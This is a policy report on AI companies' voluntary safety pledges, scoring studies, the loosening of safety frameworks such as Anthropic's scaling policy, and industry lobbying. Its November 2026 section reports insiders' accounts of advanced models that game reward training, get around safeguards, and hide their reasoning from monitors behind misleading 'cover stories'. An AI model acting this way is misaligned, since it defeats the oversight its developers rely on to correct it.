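The Trump administration loosened even its chip controls when American sales were at stake. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip made for that market. By August it had agreed to let the sales resume in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 for 25 per cent. Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Critics replied that the government was letting Nvidia sell computing power to the rival whose progress it cited as a reason not to regulate American developers.

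## What AI companies promised governments and how much they did

While the US government was writing binding rules for chip exports, it asked American developers for promises about the safety of their models. Seven companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, signed both sets.

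### The White House commitments

The table takes its quotations from the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

| Commitment | Operative words | What the words leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangers | "internal and external red-teaming" | How much testing; which result should stop a release |
| Share information on risks | "work toward information sharing" | What to share, and when |
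| Protect unreleased models from theft | "robust insider threat detection program" | What counts as robust |
| Reward outsiders who find flaws | "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" | Which flaws qualify |
| Mark AI-made audio and images | "develop robust mechanisms" | By when |
| Report on new models | "publish reports for all new significant model public releases" | Which releases are significant; how soon to report |
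| Study risks to society | "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" | Nearly everything |
| Use AI for society's greatest challenges | "support research and development" | How much support |

The testing commitment was the most detailed. It required red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find out what harm it can do, and the tests had to cover weapons, hacking, control of physical equipment and self-copying. But a company could find that its model was capable of all of these and still release it without breaking the commitment. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the British research centre GovAI, lists principles for release decisions and any mention of open models among the notable omissions.

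The July text also applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which exempted every model already on sale, including GPT-4. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best, presumably because firms such as Adobe were unlikely ever to build the world's most powerful model.

In the document, officials called the promises "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, described them as "a bridge to where we need to go", according to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*. Officials also admitted that some companies were already doing some of what they promised. PBS News' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) reported on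 the day of the announcement that nobody had settled who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

### Scoring the White House promises

A year later, most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report flaws, but not jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the White House text specifically mentions. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

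Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the fullest check of the companies' promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They then searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point for each indicator where they found enough evidence. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent and settled the rest with their co-authors.

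The 16 companies scored an average of 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could cite testing that covered every danger on the White House's list, or a standing arrangement for giving the government non-public information about risks.

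Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eleven scored zero, and the average was 17 per cent, counting Palantir as zero. The study's results table shows 23 per cent because it gives Palantir a full score by default, as the researchers did not consider it a frontier developer. Default scores also inflate the highest average, 92 per cent for marking AI-made audio and images. Half the companies made no models that produce either, and the other half averaged 84 per cent.

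For example, the companies had promised a programme to detect employees who might steal an unreleased model. For the indicator on insider threats, Wang and colleagues asked whether each company ran one "in relation to their models or AI services". Anthropic got the point because its safety framework refers to an insider risk programme. Nvidia sells such tools to customers but has not disclosed using them to protect its own models, so it did not get the point. The researchers found no evidence of a programme at OpenAI either. Palantir got its point by default, so only Anthropic earned one. That point raised Anthropic's score for protecting model weights from one third to two thirds, and its overall score by 3.3 percentage points.

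OpenAI may well have had such a programme without disclosing it, because describing how a company catches thieves would help them avoid being caught. Only the commitment on reporting required companies to publish anything. The study therefore measures what companies disclosed rather than what they did, and it acknowledges that a company with a low score may have kept its promises.

A high score can also overstate what a company did. OpenAI got both points for rewarding outsiders who find flaws, based on a 2023 announcement, but Transformer reported in 2024 that the programme excluded problems with the models themselves. OpenAI also got points for its testing, although an OpenAI whistleblower had told the Washington Post that the company squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into a week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

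The scores also can't show what companies would have done without the promises. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September signatories 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' practices already matched the commitments, which fits what White House officials had admitted. Estimating the effect of the promises would have required scores from before July 2023 or scores for similar companies that never signed.

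### The Seoul commitments

At Seoul the companies repeated all eight White House commitments and also promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Other parts of the text, which AGORA reproduces, are much looser. Companies would assess risks before and during training "as appropriate". They would be open about how they carried out their promises unless this revealed commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", which each company would judge for itself. They would also explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in assessing their models, so a company that involved no outsiders could comply by saying so.

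Shortly after the deadline, the Midas Project found that most of the 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Four more companies joined by then or soon after, bringing the total to 20. An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 11 published frameworks, including a draft from xAI, and a later version lists 12 because Nvidia had published one. Mistral, Inflection AI, Zhipu AI, 01.AI, Minimax and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi still had none. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. Of the original 16 signatories, ten had published a framework for severe risks.

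*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined what the 12 frameworks commit companies to do. The study, by researchers from the non-profit SaferAI, scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible.

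| Company | Framework score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft, Amazon | 18% |
| xAI, Nvidia | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. They typically ruled out "severe" harm without giving a number or a scenario that an outsider could check. Many wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and often left unclear who would decide. None committed to a process for finding kinds of danger not yet listed. Several measured risk relative to their competitors' models, so if every company lowered its standards together, none would break its own rules.

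The standard is demanding, since airlines and nuclear operators had decades of accidents to learn from. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median of 18, so most could do much better without devising new ones. OpenAI's 33 per cent here is consistent with its 83 per cent for the White House promises, because Wang and colleagues gave a full point for adequate evidence that a practice existed, while Stelling and colleagues graded how thorough and firm the written commitment was.

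Their scores may not reflect how companies behave, because a company could follow its framework badly or follow better rules than it publishes. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third.

### Two wider indices

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* covers more than the promises companies made to governments. It scored 13 companies out of 100 for openness about matters such as training data, computing power and how people use their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*.

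Some of the fall occurred because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) raised the bar for several indicators and added companies it had never scored before, including DeepSeek and xAI. The ranking is also a weak guide to catastrophic risk. Stanford University (2025) reports that IBM came first, yet IBM never published the framework it promised at Seoul.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is closer to the subject of the warnings. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so its grading is probably strict. None of the nine companies it graded scored above a C+. Mistral came last, although it is based in Europe, which has the strictest law. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the grades combine technical assessment with governance and transparency, so they do not certify how safely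 any particular model behaves.

| Company | White House promises (Wang and colleagues) | Framework (Stelling and colleagues) | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | Fourth place |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | None published | F |

The assessments agree roughly on who leads and who trails, though partly because they draw on many of the same published documents.

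### Three disputed promises

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It published a short one about three weeks later and a fuller one after that. To explain the delay, one of Google's product directors told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that the company had already tested the model. In an open letter in August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

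The White House text doesn't fully support either side. It has no exception for experimental releases, and anyone could use this one, but the text also sets no deadline for a report. The delay mattered more than usual because the model, as Google later disclosed, had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks, and people had been using it for weeks before they could read about its risks.

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, in time for the Paris summit. It applied only to future models, and the company promised a revised version within three months. That date passed in May without any acknowledgement on xAI's official channels, as TechCrunch reported. In July xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its safety tests. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety and also runs the Center for AI Safety, answered critics by writing that the company had tested the model for dangerous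 capabilities. It had not published the results.

xAI published its final framework in August. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI had removed specific capability thresholds that were in its February draft, including those for cyberattacks. They also say that Grok 4, which xAI had already released, exceeded the draft's cyberattack thresholds. This probably broke no promise, since the draft did not cover current models and the Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they explain why.

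OpenAI made its disputed promise to the public, not to a government. In July 2023, two weeks before the White House commitments, it announced a "superalignment" team that would work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The company promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing people familiar with the team's work, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and never gave it close to 20 per cent.

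When US senators asked about the promise that summer, OpenAI replied that it had always meant safety work across the whole company, not one team. OpenAI's original announcement gives this some support, since the company wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But the announcement was about controlling superintelligence, and "safety" can include filtering abusive content. Without figures on how OpenAI divides its computing power, outsiders can't tell whether it is keeping even the broader promise, which runs until July 2027. The promise was also for a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, so it becomes a smaller share of the total as the company grows. If the total has increased tenfold since then, the promised amount is now 2 per cent of it.

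### Whether pledges delay laws or prepare them

GovAI asked in 2023 whether the White House commitments would become a basis for regulation or an obstacle to it. In 2000, the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett had published a model of how voluntary action by companies might block regulation. In the model, citizens would gain from a strict law but have to pay for the campaign to get it. If the law is worth 100 to them and the campaign costs 30, they gain 70. If companies voluntarily provide improvements worth slightly more than 70, citizens are better off not campaigning, and the companies avoid the stricter law.

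Maxwell and his co-authors tested the idea on American factories. Companies cut their toxic emissions more in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, as one would expect if the companies were trying to head off new rules. The model predicts that AI companies need to offer very little, because few voters care enough to organise, which makes a campaign expensive.

The model's result that citizens lose nothing depends on companies delivering what they offer. If companies offer something worth 70 and deliver half of it, citizens may stay at home and end up with 35. People could check promises about toxic emissions, at least roughly, because federal law already required factories to report their emissions. Most of the AI promises came with no such reporting.

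There is some evidence that pledges took the place of law. British ministers kept relying on voluntary access to models while postponing a bill to make testing compulsory, though they also wanted to stay aligned with Washington. France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" as an alternative to binding duties in the AI Act, but their proposal failed. The pledges are hard to blame for what happened in Congress, where safety bills met unrelated obstacles. Some people close to the process thought the pledges helped. According to the newsletter Transformer, Shannon Kellogg of Amazon described the White House commitments as a foundation for work with policymakers. Others told the newsletter that the commitments let officials see prototypes of possible policies in action.

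Legislators adopted the safety framework, which companies had invented, and this is the best evidence that pledges prepared the way for law. Zhang and colleagues trace the framework through Europe's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both state laws require large developers to have one, while the European Code requires it only of companies that sign. By the time California legislated, most of the companies concerned already had a framework, which lowered their cost of complying and made it harder for them to argue that the duty was impractical.

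The companies' early work also influenced how much the laws demand. California required companies to publish a framework, as they had promised in Seoul, but did not require them to keep their promise to stop if they could not control a model's risks. Stelling and colleagues note that it is also still legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

SB 53 also does little about the companies that ignored the Seoul deadline. Its main duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, and probably none of the six signatories without a framework reached that in 2025. The law requires large developers to publish a framework, which they had already done.

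Maxwell's model also implies that companies will offer less when the threat of a law weakens. Several leading developers did loosen their frameworks after 2024, as federal legislation became less likely, but competition between them could explain this equally well.

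## Why competing companies loosened their own safety policies

Companies that loosened their safety frameworks mostly justified it by saying that a company holding back alone loses ground to its rivals. Economists call this a collective action problem. The companies would all be better off if they all held back, but each one does better by going ahead.

### A model with two companies

Suppose companies A and B each have a model that may be dangerous to develop further, and each must decide whether to pause or proceed. Each number is the value of an outcome to a company, counting both profits and the damage an accident would do to it.

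| | B pauses | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A proceeds | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Suppose two competing companies, A and B, must each choose whether to pause or proceed. If B pauses, A gets 3 points by pausing and 4 by proceeding. If B proceeds, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by proceeding. A therefore gets 1 more point by proceeding, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both proceed and get 1 point each, though they would have got 3 each if both had paused.

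A government can reverse this incentive by penalizing companies that proceed, as long as the penalty is larger than 1. With a penalty of 2, a company whose rival pauses gets 2 by proceeding and 3 by pausing. If its rival proceeds, it gets minus 1 by proceeding and 0 by pausing. Both companies therefore pause, and each gets 3 instead of 1 without incurring the penalty, so an executive can sincerely ask for a law against something the company is still doing.

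A penalty on A alone makes A worse off, because A pauses while B proceeds, and A gets 0 instead of 1. A public promise that only A makes has the same effect if A would lose more than 1 in reputation by breaking it.

A company that refuses alone can lose business to a rival, as Anthropic did in early 2026. It would not let the US Defense Department use its model Claude without restrictions. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI's gain fits the model of competition well, but the model doesn't include the customer's anger, which caused part of Anthropic's loss.

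The model also leaves out time. Companies face this choice again with every new model, so they can punish one another for proceeding. Suppose each company pauses as long as the other always has, and proceeds for ever once the other breaks ranks. Breaking ranks then earns an extra 1 now and costs 2 in every later round. If a company values each round at a fraction d of the one before, pausing pays when

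2d / (1 − d) ≥ 1, or d ≥ 1/3

Even fairly impatient companies could hold each other to a pause without a law. But they would have to see whether their rivals had really paused, and training happens out of public view. Later rounds of competition would also have to matter to them, which they won't if executives believe the next model will decide the race.

Legal liability and damage to reputation act as small penalties for companies that proceed. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the July 2026 hacking, for example, makes carelessness more expensive for every developer that could be sued next.

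The numbers also apply only if both companies think the risk is serious. A company that thinks the risk is slight might assign 3 to a world where everyone proceeds and 2 to a world where everyone pauses. It has no dilemma and would proceed even if all its rivals promised to stop. From outside, it looks the same as a company that wants to pause but keeps going because of its rivals, so a company's complaint about competition is hard to check.

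### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first safety framework of any AI company on 19 September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary by Williams and Freund. Anthropic called the framework the Responsible Scaling Policy and built it from if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards against misuse and theft.

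Anthropic grouped the safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had described the second and third levels in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them once it understood more capable models better. If its ability to train models advanced faster than its safeguards, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

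Anthropic's pause commitment always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Anthropic widened the clause in October 2024. The company might now lower its safeguards if a rival passed one of the danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then admit how much risk AI systems posed, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

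The wider clause, which was in a footnote, made every commitment conditional in principle, as Williams and Freund point out. But the front of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic had loosened smaller requirements too. In October 2024 it decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would no longer trigger stronger safeguards automatically, only more testing. It also extended the time between full rounds of tests from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, it dropped the requirement that its security stop theft by sophisticated insiders.

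Anthropic had a reason for each change. For the change concerning insiders, it argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one added little to that danger. This is plausible, but each time Anthropic was deciding how demanding its own standard should be.

### The rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own commitments include keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. The industry-wide measures include security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model, which Anthropic had previously committed to for more capable models. Anthropic wrote of these measures in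 *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic dropped its general promise to hold back if it lacked adequate safeguards. It promised instead to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and a Risk Report every three to six months on how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. It did not lower any protection already in place.

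A conditional pause survives in an appendix. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company will delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all its researchers or double the pace of AI progress:

- Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
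- Every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that its own risks are contained. Anthropic will then wait until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

The second promise, under which Anthropic holds back if everyone else does, is close to the strategy that can sustain a pause in the repeated version of the model. But a single careless competitor releases Anthropic from that promise. The first promise is also unlikely to apply while OpenAI is close behind. Anthropic promises no delay in the most probable situation, which falls between the two, where several companies are near the threshold and at least one is careless. It writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

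### Three reasons for the change

Anthropic's first reason was that its test results were ambiguous. It had expected a model to clearly cross a threshold, giving the company evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

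The second reason was political. Governments had moved slowly and had come to put competitiveness and growth first, and the US federal government had made little progress on safety. Anthropic had planned on government help because it knew in 2023 that it probably could not meet the highest requirements alone.

Anthropic's third reason for loosening its policy was that the requirements at its higher levels were hard to meet. Meeting the RAND Corporation's top security standard, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible", according to a RAND report that Anthropic cites, and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to reach, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

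The collective action problem was behind all three. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. In the two-company model, a lone pause hurts only the company that pauses. Anthropic made the stronger claim that a lone pause could leave the world less safe. This holds only if Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would overtake it, and every company finds it easy to believe that about itself. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

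### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Mowshowitz welcomed Anthropic's honesty but argued that the company had broken promises other people relied on, which would make later agreements between companies and governments harder. He identified the most important change in substance as Anthropic's willingness to reach a danger threshold first. The old escape clause had applied if a rival got there first.

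Critics could quote what Anthropic's own staff had said about the original policy. When somebody complained that it left unclear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the person could not have read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens. Habryka still thought the policy had been unworkable from the start and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thought the company should answer for having made the promise.

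Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he recalls that one aim was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, and that this required only the prospect of embarrassment, not ironclad commitments.

Anthropic had reserved the right to revise the policy, so on a strict reading it broke no rule by doing so. But it had let people believe the promise was firmer, and that belief helped it recruit staff and reassure critics.

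Williams and Freund's first reaction was "rather negative" but improved as they studied the details. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because admitting the danger in a report will cause less outcry than breaking a commitment to pause would. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own frameworks without adding transparency in return. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They especially valued the Risk Reports because these also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

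They also describe a perverse incentive in the old policy. Declaring that a model had reached a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the people who interpreted the tests had a reason to find that it fell short. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one such threshold, the ability to do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. The company admitted that the ability was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 then dropped that threshold and kept only a much higher one.

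Nothing suggests that the judgment about Opus 4.6 was dishonest, and Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. The new policy reduces the incentive but does not remove it, because a "highly capable" model still requires an outside review if Anthropic withholds important parts of its Risk Report.

### Conditional clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's two main rivals had made their promises conditional a year earlier. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed. It must then announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

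These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 clause, which did not require the company to keep stronger safeguards than its rival. But requiring safeguards "stronger than the other developer's" sets a low minimum if that developer has almost none. If several companies used such a clause, they could also weaken their safeguards in response to one another, each staying slightly above the least careful.

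Google DeepMind made vaguer commitments. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, it presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether other organisations adopted them too. The framework therefore already contained much of what Anthropic introduced in 2026, but it attracted far less criticism, probably because Google DeepMind had never promised as much.

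Even so, a company could still restrain itself. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model over potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic said the same month that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. By early September OpenAI was planning to release Astra broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). Inc. Russia reported that on 18 November OpenAI disclosed it had temporarily halted training of some systems and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards.

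The one-round model predicts that OpenAI would have done none of this. The most likely explanation is that short delays cost OpenAI little, while another accident would have been very expensive because the company was being sued over the last one and hoped to sell shares to the public. Companies seem able to delay for weeks despite competition. An indefinite pause would be much harder, and no leading developer has tried one.

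### What employees said in November 2026

Some people inside the companies doubted that this was enough. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. According to the sources, many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely.

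The sources described two technical problems. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward, sometimes by getting around safeguards. Developers also check models by reading their written reasoning, but the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story". Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

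The sources were anonymous, the article does not say how many employees it means by "many", and outsiders cannot examine the models. But a researcher Fortune (2026) had quoted in September gave a similar account, saying that more senior employees were more worried and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. These companies faced the same choice A faces when it expects B to proceed.

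OpenAI replied to Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed starting to train a recent model to improve security. It also said keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", which is a good answer to the proposal, still under debate, that companies reserve their strongest models for themselves. Unreleased models took part in the Hugging Face hack. A company can also use an internal model to build the next one, so its rivals would have little reason to see withholding a release as a pause.

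### Companies and governments waiting for each other

Anthropic cited the lack of government action as a reason for dropping its pause commitment. Semafor reported that one of its executives had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It added that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down without regulators. Governments have left much of the safety work to the companies. For example, Trump's voluntary accord of September 2026 covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

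SB 53 only partly breaks this circle. It applies to every large developer, and in the two-company model a penalty has to apply to both companies. But each company writes its own rules, and the fines are small compared with what a leading developer gains by going ahead. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so it can probably weaken its voluntary policy without changing what California can enforce.

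The companies cannot easily solve the problem by agreement either, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for the industry to improve its models more slowly, but acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. As a first step, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have. This access matters because companies can't hold one another to a slowdown they can't observe.

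Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal, and that OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei had argued that companies should set standards together in the meantime because laws take time (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked why anyone should let the industry police itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

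Earlier in the year, Williams and Freund had drawn a different conclusion from Anthropic's argument. They wrote that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should campaign more actively for stronger rules, though they recognised that the political climate made this difficult. In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a federal law that would include mandatory audits and a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

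## How AI companies lobbied on regulation

In the quarter when Amodei first called for the industry to slow down, Anthropic spent more on lobbying in Washington than ever before. OpenAI and Nvidia also set records, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). Many people blame such spending for the shortage of binding rules. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action exaggerated when he said in POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", because Anthropic has also paid for campaigns in favour of regulation. Legislators have passed several bills that much of the industry opposed, though companies often persuaded them to weaken the bills first.

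### Why a few companies can outweigh the public

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group with a lot to lose can defeat a much larger one. Suppose a safety rule would cost five developers $100 million each and be worth $4 to each of 250 million adults. The public would gain $1 billion and the companies would lose $500 million, so the rule would be worth adopting. A developer that spends $1 million on lobbying can expect to gain if this raises the chance of defeating the rule by more than one percentage point. Someone with $4 at stake has little reason even to write a letter, since they will get the benefit anyway if other people campaign for the rule successfully.

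George Stigler, another economist, argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because they can shape it to keep competitors out. The usual example is a licence that only large companies can afford, and Ng had something like it in mind when he accused large technology companies of spreading fear to hurt open-source rivals. Officials don't have to be corrupt for this to happen. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies can also gain influence by knowing more than the regulator, hiring its staff and deciding which questions it considers.

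Dickinson treats the work of Olson and Stigler as a reason to legislate less, since companies like Google and Facebook will probably shape the rules meant to constrain them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a central AI regulator could also come under pressure from groups whose work AI threatens, such as lawyers, universities and media companies. Both are good reasons for caution about giving an agency wide discretion. But an industry that can influence the content of a rule may also be able to block it, so the theory predicts too little regulation as well as bad regulation.

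### How much companies spent

The number of organisations lobbying the US government on AI has grown quickly. OpenSecrets, a non-profit that tracks money in politics, counted 458 in 2023 and 648 in 2024, an increase of 41 per cent. Truthout gives OpenSecrets' count for 2025 as 774, up another 19 per cent. A widely repeated figure of 141 per cent for the 2024 increase is wrong, because it is the 2024 count as a percentage of the 2023 count. It appears in a TechCrunch report, *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025). Tech Edition's *AI companies increased federal lobbying in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025) then applied it to the amount of money spent.

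Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts 1,332 lobbyists who reported working on AI in 2022, or 11 per cent of all federal lobbyists. By 2025 there were 3,570, or 26 per cent, though AI was only a small part of the work for many of them. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

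The table shows what four companies reported spending on federal lobbying on all subjects.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to the end of September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $24.4 million | $26.3 million | $11.9 million from April to September alone |
| Nvidia | $0.6 million | $5 million to $6 million | $6.0 million |
| Anthropic | $0.7 million | $3.1 million | About $5.6 million |
| OpenAI | $1.8 million | Just under $3 million | About $3.7 million |

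Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) puts Nvidia's lobbying total for 2025 at $6 million, while the campaign group Issue One counted almost $5 million, according to Particle's *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. Nvidia also uses a different accounting method from OpenAI and Anthropic, so its figures are not strictly comparable with theirs. The 2026 totals for OpenAI and Anthropic add Infobae's third-quarter figures to the figures in Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

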